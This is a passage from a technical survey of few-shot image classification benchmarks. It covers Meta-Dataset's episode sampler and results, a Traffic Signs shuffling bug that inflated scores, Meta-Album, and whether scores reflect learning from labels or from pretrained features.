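Using more classes or a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1 slowed the fading of in-context learning but didn't stop it. Chan and colleagues' model, which had both in-context and in-weight learning, may therefore have been at a temporary stage of training. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) also suggests this. It divided Omniglot into 20 common and 1,603 rare characters and used only two examples per context. In-context learning appeared first for the rare characters, then faded as the amount of training data grew.

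The best way Singh and colleagues found to keep in-context learning from fading was L2 regularisation, a close relative of weight decay. At moderate strength, it prevented fading for as long as they trained, but left the model with little or no in-weights learning. Applying the penalty only to the attention layers, which compare elements of the sequence, did not help. Applying it only to the image encoder or to the layers between the attention layers did, and earlier research suggests that transformers store facts in those intermediate layers. As in Yin and colleagues' work, the penalty was useful when applied to the parts of the network that can memorise rather than the parts that use the examples.

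Fading also requires something that the model can memorise. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a theoretical study of in-context classification, makes this point about its usual training setup, in which every context has a new set of class vectors. Training uses about 410 million sets, far too many to store in the weights.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) has the most recent results. It used Chan and colleagues' Omniglot sequences and again found that in-context learning rose early and then declined. It compared an ordinary transformer with two alternatives, one that starts shallow and gains layers during training and one that runs the same layers repeatedly. Both alternatives relied more on context than the ordinary model, though in the repeated-layer model this could weaken in-weights learning.

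### Effects of the tasks and effects of the model

Some of these findings are about the benchmark, because the tasks alone determine whether memorisation can succeed and how much a model would have to store. Whichever network is used, fixed labels allow memorisation, and label shuffling or a shared random offset prevents it. Whoever builds the tasks also chooses the number of classes and how often they recur.

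Whether a model memorises, and after how many training steps, depends on the model and its training settings. Weight decay, network width, and the use of attention rather than recurrence all affect this. The 83.3% accuracy of meta-regularised MAML and the fading of in-context learning also reflect how particular models behave on tasks that can be solved either by memorising or by using the support set.

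The standard sampler shuffles labels between tasks, so a model can't succeed by memorising them, and ordinary Omniglot and mini-ImageNet scores therefore barely measure a method's resistance to memorisation. When Yao, Zhang and Finn tested meta-regularisation on 12 mini-ImageNet classes with shuffled labels, it scored 38.4%, against 38.3% for plain MAML. Similarly, in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, when labels varied between sequences, the transformers differed mainly in when and how consistently they began to learn from context.

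## How Meta-Dataset draws its tasks

Meta-Dataset takes its images from ten existing datasets, and its sampler varies the number of classes and the number of support images per class from one episode to the next. The standard sampler fixes both numbers, so it can't produce some realistic tasks. For example, a biologist may need to tell apart a dozen species, with three photographs of a rare one and 50 of a common one.

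### Three complaints and ten datasets

Triantafillou and colleagues had three complaints about the older benchmarks. The tasks are all the same size and balanced across classes. The training and test classes come from the same dataset, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle a new kind of image. The standard sampler picks classes without regard to how they are related, so an average over random episodes hides any difference in accuracy between telling dogs from chairs and telling breeds of dog apart.

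The table shows the ten datasets, with the class counts from the project's code repository on GitHub.

| Dataset | Contents | Training classes | Validation classes | Test classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs of animals and objects | 712 | 158 | 130 |
| Omniglot | Handwritten characters | 883 | 81 | 659 |
| Aircraft | Aircraft models | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Birds | Bird species | 140 | 30 | 30 |
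| Textures | Surfaces and patterns | 33 | 7 | 7 |
| Quick Draw | Doodles from an online game | 241 | 52 | 52 |
| Fungi | Wild mushrooms | 994 | 200 | 200 |
| VGG Flower | Flowers | 71 | 15 | 16 |
| Traffic Signs | German road signs | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| MSCOCO | Objects cropped from everyday photographs | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Traffic Signs and MSCOCO supply no training classes, so they test whether a model can classify images from a dataset it has never seen. Many later papers add three more test-only datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Quick Draw accounts for about 50 million of Meta-Dataset's roughly 53 million images.

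Triantafillou and colleagues divided ImageNet's classes using WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts in which a malamute is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of carnivore. They used every class under "carnivore" for validation, every class under "device" for testing, and the rest for training. This keeps related classes together, as in tieredImageNet, but the ImageNet score depends entirely on devices. For Omniglot, they kept Lake and colleagues' original division by alphabet, but used the five smallest training alphabets for validation.

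### Choosing the classes

All the classes in an episode come from one dataset. In training, the sampler first picks a dataset, each with equal probability. At test, researchers normally run 600 episodes on each dataset and report the scores separately. The next step depends on the dataset:

- **ImageNet:** The sampler picks a concept from the hierarchy, such as musical instruments, and uses every class below it. The concept must cover at least 5 classes and no more than 392. If it covers more than 50, the sampler picks 50 of them at random.
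- **Omniglot:** The sampler picks an alphabet, then a number of classes, then that many characters from the alphabet.
- **The other eight datasets:** The sampler picks a number of classes from 5 to 50, or to however many the dataset has if that is fewer, then draws that many at random.

The ImageNet procedure addresses the third complaint. Classes in an episode are similar when drawn from a narrow concept and more mixed when drawn from a broad one. Triantafillou and colleagues expected similar classes to be harder to tell apart, and tested this with episodes of two ImageNet classes. Pairs closer in the hierarchy tended to be harder among the training classes, but they found no significant trend among the test classes.

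The score from guessing depends on the number of classes in an episode. Textures has only seven test classes, so its episodes have five, six or seven, and guessing gets about 17% on average. Quick Draw's episodes have 5 to 50 classes, and guessing gets about 5% on average. Prototypical Networks scored 65% on both after training on all the datasets, which is a much larger improvement over guessing on Quick Draw.

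Because the number of classes varies between episodes, Triantafillou and colleagues set MAML's output layer to zero at the start of each episode and meta-train only the layers beneath it. This also stops MAML from memorising label numbers in its output layer. The model gives every class the same probability before it adapts, and renumbering the classes just renumbers its predictions, as with Prototypical Networks.

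### Choosing the images

After drawing $N$ classes, the sampler sets the number of images to take from each. Let $M_c$ be the number of images of class $c$ in the dataset.

1. **Query images per class.** Every class gets the same number, at most 10 and at most half of the smallest class:

$$q = \min\Big\{10,\ \min_c \lfloor 0.5\,M_c \rfloor\Big\}$$

2. **Size of the support set.** The sampler draws a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 at random. Each class adds a share $\beta$ of its remaining images to the total, counting at most 100 of them, and the total can't exceed 500:

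$$B = \min\Big\{500,\ \sum_c \big\lceil \beta \min\{100,\ M_c - q\} \big\rceil\Big\}$$

3. **Each class's proportion of the support set.** This follows the size of the class, with some noise. The sampler draws $\alpha_c$ uniformly between $\log 0.5$ and $\log 2$, which multiplies the size of the class by something between a half and two:

$$R_c = \frac{e^{\alpha_c} M_c}{\sum_{c'} e^{\alpha_{c'}} M_{c'}}$$

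4. **Support images per class.** Every class gets one image, and the sampler divides the rest of the total in these proportions, as far as each class has enough images left:

$$k_c = \min\big\{\lfloor R_c\,(B - N) \rfloor + 1,\ M_c - q\big\}$$

Suppose an episode has five classes with 40, 60, 100, 200 and 600 images, $\beta$ is 0.2, and the noise terms $\alpha_c$ are all zero.

| Images in the class | 40 | 60 | 100 | 200 | 600 |
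|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query images | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Images left | 30 | 50 | 90 | 190 | 590 |
| Added to the support total | 6 | 10 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Support images received | 3 | 5 | 7 | 14 | 42 |

Half of the smallest class is 20 images, so the limit of 10 queries applies. The support total is 74. Each of the five classes gets one image, which leaves 69 to divide. The largest class holds 60% of all images, so its share of the 69 is 41.4, which the sampler rounds down to 41. With its guaranteed image, the class gets 42. Because of the rounding, the support set has 71 images instead of 74.

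The largest class adds 20 images to the total but receives 42, because step 2 limits what a large class can add and step 4 does not limit what it can receive in the same way. With $\beta$ at 1, it would receive 220. Later papers sometimes simplify the sampler by describing it as giving each class between 1 and 100 images.

This imbalance is meant to be realistic, on the assumption that a dataset has more images of more common things. The assumption can't apply to Omniglot or Aircraft, which have the same number of images of every class, so any imbalance in their tasks comes from the noise alone.

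The formulas also determine how often an episode is "few-shot". Omniglot has 20 drawings of each character, so 10 are left after the query set, and one episode in ten has exactly one support drawing per character. Quick Draw has thousands of drawings per class, and only about one episode in a hundred has one support drawing for every class. Its 5-way episodes average around 50 support drawings per class. The limit of 500 images brings this down to about 10 in 50-way episodes, so episodes with more classes tend to have fewer examples of each. A Quick Draw score therefore mostly measures how well a method uses dozens of examples.

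### The results from 2020

Triantafillou and colleagues tested seven methods, training each once on ImageNet alone and once on all eight training datasets. Five used episodic training: Matching Networks, Prototypical Networks, MAML, Relation Networks and a new method, Proto-MAML. Relation Networks train a small network to predict whether a query matches a prototype. Proto-MAML is MAML with an output layer that starts from the weights equivalent to a Prototypical Network. Both versions of MAML used approximate gradients to reduce computation. The two baselines without episodic training were nearest neighbours and fine-tuning, which here could adjust the whole network as well as a new output layer.

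Meta-Dataset summarizes each method's results by its average rank over the ten datasets. The most accurate method on a dataset gets rank 1, and methods that are statistically indistinguishable share a rank.

| Method | Average rank, trained on ImageNet | Average rank, trained on all datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-MAML | 1.85 | 1.5 |
| Prototypical Networks | 2.65 | 2.85 |
| Fine-tuning baseline | 2.9 | 3.6 |
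| MAML | 3.7 | 4.25 |
| Matching Networks | 4.65 | 4.95 |
| Nearest-neighbour baseline | 5.7 | 5.05 |
| Relation Networks | 6.55 | 5.8 |

A method's average rank depends on which other methods are in the list. On the repository's leaderboard for models trained on ImageNet, Proto-MAML's average rank worsened from 1.85 to 8.25 as the list grew from seven methods to 15, although its accuracy hadn't changed.

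The fine-tuning baseline ranked third in both columns, but it beat the other methods easily on some datasets. After ImageNet training, it scored 68.7% on Aircraft and 66.8% on Traffic Signs, while the best of the other methods scored 56.2% and 50.9%. Both datasets look quite unlike ImageNet, so adjusting the network to the new images may have helped more than meta-training did. Episodic training also gave the meta-learners only a modest advantage, since versions trained without it often did about as well.

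Training on more datasets helped less than one might expect. Prototypical Networks gained 20 points on Omniglot, 18 on Aircraft and 16 on Quick Draw, but changed by less than two points on most other datasets and lost six on ImageNet. Other methods showed a similar pattern, with a few exceptions, such as nearest neighbours gaining 16 points on Birds. Omniglot, Aircraft and Quick Draw are the datasets where a model trained on ImageNet has the most to learn about how the images look. The loss on ImageNet may be partly due to the sampler, which picks datasets with equal probability and so draws only one training episode in eight from ImageNet. *Learning a Universal Template for Few-shot Dataset Generalization*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, took half of its training examples from ImageNet.

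The ranking also depends on the number of support images. Prototypical Networks and Proto-MAML did best when a class had very few support images but gained little from more. Fine-tuning, Matching Networks and MAML started lower and improved faster. A sampler that produced more one-shot episodes would therefore favour the first two methods, so Triantafillou and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at different numbers of classes and examples alongside the average. Accuracy also fell as the number of classes rose, though part of that fall may come from the 500-image limit, which leaves fewer examples per class in episodes with more classes.

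MAML's results changed a great deal shortly before publication, after John Bronskill suggested larger gradient steps for adapting to the support set. Increasing the step size from 0.01 to about 0.1 raised MAML's accuracy from 36.1% to 45.5% on ImageNet and from 34.5% to 56.2% on Aircraft. MAML had done worse than nearest neighbours on nine of the ten datasets, but with the larger steps it did better on eight. Readers of only the earlier version would have reached nearly the opposite conclusion about MAML because of one setting that isn't part of the benchmark.

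### The Traffic Signs fault

The images in Traffic Signs come from video. Each physical sign appears in 30 successive, nearly identical frames, which the original files keep together. If a program reads the images in file order, an episode's support and query sets are likely to contain frames of the same sign, and the model only has to match near-duplicates. Proper shuffling makes this rare, because a class has roughly a thousand images and so dozens of different signs.

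In GitHub issue 54, *No shuffling of examples in introduction notebook*, the maintainers explain how this happened. Meta-Dataset's introductory notebook left out the setting that shuffles the images within each class, and shuffling was off by default. Researchers who copied the example into their own code got inflated scores on Traffic Signs. Meta-Dataset's own training program set the option correctly, so the results from 2020 should be unaffected.

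The fault affected several well-known methods. Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues found it in the code for SUR, which trains a separate network on each dataset and selects features from those networks to suit the task. They corrected it before running the experiments in *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020), and warned that it had affected training as well as evaluation. Late in 2020, a Cambridge research group corrected three of its code repositories, including the one for the method CNAPs.

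An appendix to *Learning a Universal Template for Few-shot Dataset Generalization* (2021) gives scores with and without shuffling. The paper introduces FLUTE, which trains one shared network on all the datasets and adjusts a small set of its parameters for each task.

| Method | Traffic Signs, unshuffled | Traffic Signs, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| FLUTE | 74.8% | 58.4% |
| Simple CNAPS | 73.5% | 59.2% |
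| SUR | 70.4% | 53.4% |
| URT | 69.4% | 51.1% |

Accuracy drops by 14 to 18 points when the images are shuffled. For FLUTE, both figures come from the same trained model, so the order of the images must account for the whole difference. Without shuffling, all four methods appear to beat the fine-tuning baseline from 2020, which scored 66.7% after training on all datasets, but with shuffling they all trail it by at least seven points. The problem hardly shows in the other datasets, because their neighbouring images are not frames of the same video.

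The maintainers corrected the notebook and changed the data preparation program to shuffle the Traffic Signs images once at the start. Neither change fixes data that people had already prepared or code they had already borrowed from the notebook. On the leaderboard, the maintainers therefore ask anyone affected to evaluate their model again on shuffled images, and preferably to retrain it. Traffic Signs scores from different papers may come from different versions, so it helps to check which one each paper used.

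The same fault appeared in an unofficial Meta-Dataset reader for PyTorch, a machine-learning library. In GitHub's *shuffle buffer issue*, a user noticed that the reader's Traffic Signs scores seemed too high. The first repair shuffled only ten images at a time, and raising this to the recommended 1,000 used too much memory. The developer eventually indexed where each image was stored so that the program could fetch images in any order.

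While checking the repair, the developer also found that the official code and the PyTorch reader shrink photographs differently. PyTorch smooths the image first, which avoids jagged artefacts, but the official code doesn't. For one simple method, smoothing alone raised accuracy on ImageNet from 52.7% to 59.7%, a larger gain than many papers present as progress.

### Meta-Album's simpler tasks

Meta-Album, which Ullah and colleagues built for a series of competitions, is a later attempt at the same goal. It contains 40 datasets from ten domains. Its commonly used "Mini" version takes up 3.9 gigabytes, compared with about 210 for Meta-Dataset, because every image is shrunk to 128 × 128 pixels and each class has exactly 40 images.

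Triantafillou and colleagues treat uneven class sizes as part of a realistic task, while Ullah and colleagues avoid them as a source of bias in the experiment. In the "any-way any-shot" tasks that Ullah and colleagues use, the number of classes varies from 2 to 20 and the number of support images per class from 1 to 20, but every class in a task has the same number of images. This makes it easier to see what causes a change in accuracy, but leaves out a difficulty that people often face in practice. Meta-Album also does little about the third complaint, since it normally draws classes without regard to how similar they are. Ullah and colleagues would like to build tasks from related classes, but only a few of their datasets come with the necessary hierarchy.

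Meta-Album's cross-domain tests divide whole datasets between training and testing, so every test dataset is new to the model. The domains can still overlap. For example, a model may train on fungi and be tested on flowers, both of which Meta-Album classes as plants.

The organisers also chose datasets on which their baseline methods scored within a certain range, because tasks that are too easy or too hard don't separate the competitors. This is sensible for a competition, but it makes an average score on Meta-Album a poor measure of how hard few-shot problems are in general.

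Prototypical Networks did best in nearly all of the tests, and a fine-tuning baseline beat MAML and Matching Networks. In tasks of varying size, accuracy correlated much more strongly with the number of classes (−0.55) than with the number of support images (0.1). This is partly because random guessing is right 50% of the time with two classes and 5% of the time with 20.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

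Researchers still use Meta-Dataset, but not always with its own sampler. *Task-Level Contrastiveness for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2025) uses it to test a method that trains models to group similar tasks together. *FAD* (2025) reports results both with the official sampler and with exactly five support images per class, a setting it describes as more challenging. It trains on the usual eight datasets and also tests on the five that a model never sees in training.

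*Free Lunch to Meet the Gap* (2025) departs further from the official rules by always using five classes per episode, each with a random number of support images from 1 to 100. Random guessing therefore gets 20% on every dataset, versus about 5% on Quick Draw under the official rules, so the paper's scores can't be compared with those on the leaderboard.

Other researchers have changed the datasets. VTAB+MD, a 2021 benchmark that merges Meta-Dataset with another collection, uses ImageNet only for training. Xu, Frank and Holmes (2025), in *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification*, used an extended Meta-Dataset to test a classifier built on top of a network whose weights stay fixed. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) borrows several of the datasets and applies the carnivore and device division to a collection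 of sketches. It combines both groups into 288 new classes instead of keeping one for validation.

Many papers still use the older benchmarks. *DVLA-RL* (2026), which combines images with language, reports results on eight datasets, including mini-ImageNet, tieredImageNet and CIFAR-FS, but not on Meta-Dataset as a whole. *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (2026) tests language models that can also process images. It uses mini-ImageNet's 20 test classes and less familiar material such as Lego bricks, yoga poses and Egyptian hieroglyphs. It also tests on all 100 Aircraft classes, while Meta-Dataset uses only 15 of them for testing.

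Meta-Album is also used outside its competitions. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) chose it over Meta-Dataset because its datasets are more even in size and its domains are clearly separated. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) turned the cross-domain competition into a research problem for AI agents, which have to devise a better few-shot method, with five datasets for training and five for testing. *Towards Autoregressive Neural Network Parameter Generation* (2026) uses 30 of the datasets to train a network that produces the weights of other networks, then tests it on datasets such as CIFAR-10 and Aircraft. The paper notes that these new datasets come from domains already covered in training, since the training data includes dogs and aeroplanes.

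## Whether scores reflect learning from labels or good image features

On Meta-Dataset, a fine-tuned ordinary classifier came third of seven methods, ahead of MAML and Matching Networks. Results like this made researchers doubt that few-shot scores measure learning from a few labels. Their argument has three steps:

1. A high score on new classes should show that a model learned those classes from the support labels.
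2. If a method that cannot learn from those labels scores as high, the score doesn't show this.
3. On popular benchmarks, such methods do score about as high.

Most of the evidence offered for the last step of the argument comes from methods that do learn from the support labels. An ordinary classifier with a new output layer fits that layer to the labels, though it was never trained on episodes to do so. Its success is evidence against the stronger claim that the score shows meta-training taught the model how to learn. *Are Few-Shot Learning Benchmarks too Simple?* (Huang, Larochelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) tested the argument more directly by hiding the support labels.

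### Grouping support images without their labels

Huang and colleagues begin with eight drawings from Omniglot's Mongolian alphabet. Someone who has never seen the script can still sort them into three characters without labels, because the rule, "group by character", is familiar. If the images were shapes in various colours and borders, the same person could sort them by shape, colour or border, and would need labelled examples to know which was right. Huang and colleagues suspected that the images in few-shot benchmarks can also be sorted without labels, since every Omniglot class is a character and every mini-ImageNet class is a kind of object.

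Their method, Centroid Networks, trains in the same way as Prototypical Networks, with labels. It differs only at test time. A 5-way 5-shot episode goes as follows:

1. The network turns the 25 support images into embeddings, without their labels.
2. A clustering algorithm places five centroids close to zero, with a little random noise to separate them.
3. The algorithm divides each image among the centroids. Nearer centroids get larger shares, and each centroid's shares must add up to five images.
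4. It moves each centroid to the weighted average of its images, then repeats step 3 until the centroids settle.
5. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard way to find the best pairing between two lists, pairs clusters with classes so that as many support images as possible get their correct label.
6. Each query image gets the class of the nearest centroid.

The clustering algorithm, Sinkhorn K-Means, looks for the centroids and shares that minimise

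$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_{ij}\,\|x_i - c_j\|^2 - \gamma H(p), \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{j} p_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{n} \ \text{ and } \ \sum_{i} p_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{K}$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $c_j$ is a centroid, and $p_{ij}$ is the share of image $i$ assigned to centroid $j$. The double sum is small when images lie near their centroids. The entropy term $H(p)$ favors spreading the shares out, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The last condition makes all clusters the same size.

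Step 5 uses the support labels only to name the clusters. There are about $6.2 \times 10^{14}$ ways to label 25 images with five of each class, so the labels carry about 49 bits. Naming five clusters takes at most 6.9 of those bits, the same amount that label shuffling adds. The model has to infer the other 42 bits from the images. With one support image per class, there is nothing to group, and naming the clusters reveals every label. The test is therefore informative only when each class has several support images.

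The table compares Centroid Networks with Prototypical Networks from the implementations that Huang and colleagues built on. Episodes are 5-way 5-shot unless otherwise stated. CUB is a collection of bird photographs that Meta-Dataset also uses.

| | With support labels | Without support labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 99.7% | 99.1% | 0.6 |
| Omniglot, 20-way | 98.9% | 98.1% | 0.8 |
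| mini-ImageNet, four-layer network | 71.3% | 57.6% | 13.8 |
| mini-ImageNet, 12-layer residual network | 80.5% | 69.9% | 10.7 |
| tieredImageNet, 12-layer residual network | 84.0% | 75.4% | 8.7 |
| CUB, four-layer network | 75.3% | 66.1% | 9.2 |
| mini-ImageNet to CUB, four-layer network | 62.5% | 47.0% | 15.5 |

On pooled Omniglot, the model needs the labels for little more than naming the groups. Labels matter more on mini-ImageNet, but without them the better network still keeps about four fifths of its advantage over random guessing.

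The Omniglot result is weaker on harder versions of the test. When Huang and colleagues used episodes of 20 to 47 characters from a single alphabet that was new to the model, the clusters matched the true characters for 86.8% of drawings, compared with 99.1% in pooled 20-way episodes. The drop comes partly from the larger number of characters and partly from the similarity of characters within an alphabet.

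### What the clustering knows in advance

Centroid Networks are given the number of classes and the number of images in each, which a biologist with a pile of unsorted photographs would not know. The standard sampler makes both easy to supply because each of its episodes has the same number of images in every class.

Making the clusters equal in size may help a great deal. Ordinary K-means, which lets clusters be any size, grouped 83.5% of drawings correctly in 5-way Omniglot episodes when it used Prototypical Network embeddings. Centroid Networks grouped 99.6% correctly. Huang and colleagues found that Sinkhorn K-Means was the main reason for the improvement, but they didn't separate the effect of equal sizes from any benefit of the algorithm depending less on where the centroids start. They also trained the Omniglot network with an extra penalty that pulls images of the same class together.

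On Meta-Dataset, where class sizes vary, Centroid Networks can use the true sizes but still scored far below Prototypical Networks. After training on ImageNet, Centroid Networks scored 26.4% on new ImageNet classes and 22.0% on Traffic Signs, while Prototypical Networks scored 44.1% and 46.1%. Even after training on all eight datasets, Centroid Networks reached only 66.3% on Omniglot, compared with 81.9% for Prototypical Networks.

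Huang and colleagues conclude that support labels matter more when the test images come from a different domain than the training images. The bird results support this. With the same test birds and the same kind of network, hiding the labels lowers the score by 9.2 points when the model has trained on other birds and by 15.5 points when it has trained on mini-ImageNet. The Meta-Dataset results are less clear. For models trained on ImageNet, the drop is 17.7 points on ImageNet and 17.4 on MSCOCO, which supplied no training images. Large, uneven episodes probably make clustering difficult whatever the domain.

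### Ignoring labels and barely needing them

A model that has memorised fixed labels also solves its training tasks without using the support labels, but it relies on what it has stored about the training classes, so it fails on new ones. A Centroid Network succeeds on characters it has never seen because it places drawings of the same character close together.

Swapping two class numbers throughout the support set would swap the Centroid Network's answers, as it would a Prototypical Network's, but not the other model's. Mislabelling just one of the 25 support images would not normally change the answers of the Centroid Network or the other model. It might change a Prototypical Network's answers, because it would shift two of the prototypes.

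The remedies also differ. Label shuffling prevents memorisation by changing the training tasks, but it does not make test classes harder to separate, so a correctly shuffled benchmark can still require very little learning from labels. To require more, a benchmark would need classes that look alike, or tasks in which the same images could be sorted by more than one rule.

### Ordinary training with a simple last step

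Chen and colleagues retrained two ordinary classifiers and four meta-learners under the same conditions. One of the classifiers, "Baseline++", is the plain baseline with a different output layer. This layer compares the directions of embeddings and class weights, which encourages images of the same class to cluster tightly. The table gives accuracy on 5-way mini-ImageNet.

| | Four layers, 1-shot | Four layers, 5-shot | 18 layers, 1-shot | 18 layers, 5-shot |
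|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 42.1% | 62.5% | 51.8% | 74.3% |
| Baseline++ | 48.2% | 66.4% | 51.9% | 75.7% |
| Matching Networks | 48.1% | 63.5% | 52.9% | 68.9% |
| Prototypical Networks | 44.4% | 64.2% | 54.2% | 73.7% |
| MAML | 46.5% | 62.7% | 49.6% | 65.7% |
| Relation Networks | 49.3% | 66.6% | 52.5% | 69.8% |

With the deeper network and five support images, both ordinary classifiers beat every meta-learner. Earlier papers had underestimated the plain baseline partly because they trained it without cropping, flipping or recolouring the images. In Chen and colleagues' runs, skipping these steps lowered its five-shot accuracy from 62.5% to 54.5%.

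Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) used an even simpler method in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*. They trained a network to tell all the training classes apart, froze it, and fitted a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) to the embeddings of each support set. On mini-ImageNet this scored 62.0% with one support image per class and 79.6% with five, about the same as MetaOptNet, a leading meta-learner at the time, which scored 62.6% and 78.6%. On tieredImageNet it beat the best earlier method by about three points in the one-shot test.

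The network can also be trained without labels and score about as well. Tian and colleagues trained a larger network by self-supervision, teaching it to recognise altered versions of the same photograph. The better of two such methods scored 56.1% and 73.9% on mini-ImageNet, compared with 57.6% and 73.8% for the same type of network trained with labels.

On Meta-Dataset, Tian and colleagues compared their frozen network with the best earlier score by any method on each dataset. Their network scored higher on nine of the ten datasets and averaged 68.0%, against 60.9% for the best earlier scores. Its Traffic Signs score of 77.5% may be inflated, because it dates from March 2020, before several groups corrected the shuffling fault. Without that dataset, the average lead is still 6.7 points. On Aircraft, Textures and Traffic Signs, the best earlier score came from the fine-tuning baseline.

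How a method uses the support labels can still affect its score, even when the features are fixed. With the same frozen mini-ImageNet features, nearest neighbours scored 70.0% on five-shot episodes and logistic regression scored 78.3%. Both methods used the same 25 labels per episode, yet the eight-point gain is larger than most differences between competing methods. In one-shot episodes the gain was only 2.5 points, which Tian and colleagues attribute to the scale of the features.

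### Meta-learners without meta-training

A fairer way to measure what meta-training adds is to keep a method's classification rule and change only how the network is trained. For their "inference-only" baselines, Triantafillou and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, removed its output layer, and classified the test episodes using the rule from Prototypical Networks, Matching Networks or Proto-MAML. Relation Networks have no such baseline because the small network that compares images has to be trained on episodes.

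Meta-training usually gave a small improvement over these baselines when the training images came from ImageNet alone. With training images from all eight datasets, the improvement often disappeared, and meta-training sometimes lowered accuracy.

The two kinds of training also overlap more than their names suggest. Triantafillou and colleagues let their meta-learners start from the weights of an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which often helped. Huang and colleagues' mini-ImageNet networks were likewise trained first as ordinary classifiers and then on episodes. A meta-learner's published score may therefore depend a good deal on ordinary classification training.

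### Fine-tuning against meta-learning on VTAB+MD

*A Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark to Compare Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches* (Dumoulin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) combined Meta-Dataset with VTAB, a collection of varied image tasks that researchers use to test fine-tuning, to form VTAB+MD. Each VTAB task supplies 1,000 labelled images, and the tasks involve medical scans, satellite pictures and judgements about simulated scenes. *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (2021) tabulates the VTAB+MD results and adds its own result for Simple CNAPs with LITE, a memory-saving technique.

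| | Network | Meta-Dataset part | VTAB part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Transfer (fine-tuning) | ResNet-18 | 71.5% | 64.3% |
| Meta-Dataset's fine-tuning baseline | ResNet-18 | 63.4% | 55.6% |
| Prototypical Networks | ResNet-18 | 60.3% | 40.2% |
| Proto-MAML | ResNet-18 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| CrossTransformers (meta-learner) | ResNet-34 | 71.6% | 50.5% |
| Simple CNAPs with LITE (meta-learner) | EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9% | 51.4% |

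On Meta-Dataset's tasks, the best meta-learners match or beat a small-network version of Big Transfer, but on VTAB even the closest trails it by 12.9 points. A larger version of Big Transfer leads on both, even when trained only on ImageNet.

The meta-learners probably did worse on VTAB because they learned too little from the labels, so the result shouldn't be read as more evidence that only features matter. The 1,000 labelled images give a method plenty to learn from, and Big Transfer updates its network on them thousands of times. Proto-MAML takes only a few steps, and Dumoulin and colleagues think this limit outweighs the benefit of its meta-trained starting point.

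The two fine-tuning methods also differ by about eight points on each part, despite using the same type of network. A fine-tuning baseline can therefore be strong or weak depending on its settings, so comparing meta-learning methods with only one version of it proves little about meta-learning.

Practical constraints also limit meta-learners' scores. A support set on Meta-Dataset can contain 500 images, and episodic training normally has to process them together, which restricts the size of the images and the network. Simple CNAPs scored 68.4% on the Meta-Dataset part with 84-pixel images, and 73.9% with the larger images that LITE made possible.

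### Feature reuse in MAML

MAML seems the best candidate for real learning within an episode, since it adjusts the whole network to each support set. The output layer has to change because the same class, such as boxer, may be labeled 1 in one episode and 4 in the next. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, therefore asked whether the layers beneath it also change in any useful way.

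"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" (Raghu et al., 2020) trained MAML normally on mini-ImageNet, then froze all four convolutional layers during test episodes. One-shot accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3%, and five-shot accuracy from 63.1% to 61.0%. The paper also compared each layer's activations before and after adaptation, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the output layer below 0.5.

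Next they removed the lower layers' adaptation from training too. This variant, ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), scored 46.7% and 61.5%, and each training step ran 1.7 times as fast. At test time, they then discarded the trained output layer and classified each query by a vote over the support images' labels, weighted by each image's similarity to the query, as in Matching Networks. This took no gradient steps and scored 48.0% and 62.2%.

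So MAML's test accuracy on these benchmarks comes almost entirely from features that exist before the episode begins. The support labels still matter, because the votes depend on them. The experiments show that the model doesn't have to learn new features from a support set. This conclusion is weaker than Huang and colleagues' result on Omniglot.

Another of Raghu and colleagues' experiments favours meta-training. They trained the same small network in several ways and applied the weighted vote to each.

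| Training on mini-ImageNet | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.4% | 61.5% |
| ANIL | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| Ordinary classifier on all training classes | 39.7% | 54.4% |
| No training | 32.9% | 43.2% |
| One shared output layer for all episodes | 26.5% | 34.2% |

The scores in the last row are lower than an untrained network's, probably because shuffled labels give a shared output layer contradictory targets. The ordinary classifier's features score seven to nine points below MAML's, which seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who reached 55.3% and 71.6% with an ordinary classifier that also had four layers. A well-trained ordinary classifier can therefore do much better than Raghu and colleagues' version, although the two results aren't strictly comparable because Tian and colleagues used more filters and logistic regression as the last step.

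Reusing features may also be a weakness. *Meta-ticket* (2022) points to BOIL, a variant that does the opposite of ANIL by adapting the lower layers and freezing the output layer. BOIL beat MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different dataset, which suggests that MAML's reliance on existing features suits benchmarks whose test classes resemble the training classes.

### What episodes cost

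Laenen and Bertinetto, who had argued that episodes waste training pairs, also tested whether the pairs that episodes keep are especially useful. Their alternative, Neighbourhood Component Analysis, normally compares every image in a batch with every other, but for this test they trained it on randomly chosen subsets of pairs. Its accuracy was close to that of Prototypical and Matching Networks that used the same fraction of pairs, so selecting pairs through episodes worked no better than selecting them at random.

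Training in episodes lowers accuracy modestly. On mini-ImageNet with a 12-layer network, Prototypical Networks scored 59.8% in the one-shot test and 75.4% in the five-shot test when trained with the episode sizes that Snell and colleagues recommended. Tuning those sizes raised the scores to 61.3% and 77.8%, and training without episodes raised them further to 62.6% and 78.3%. Most of the five-shot gain came from tuning the episode sizes.

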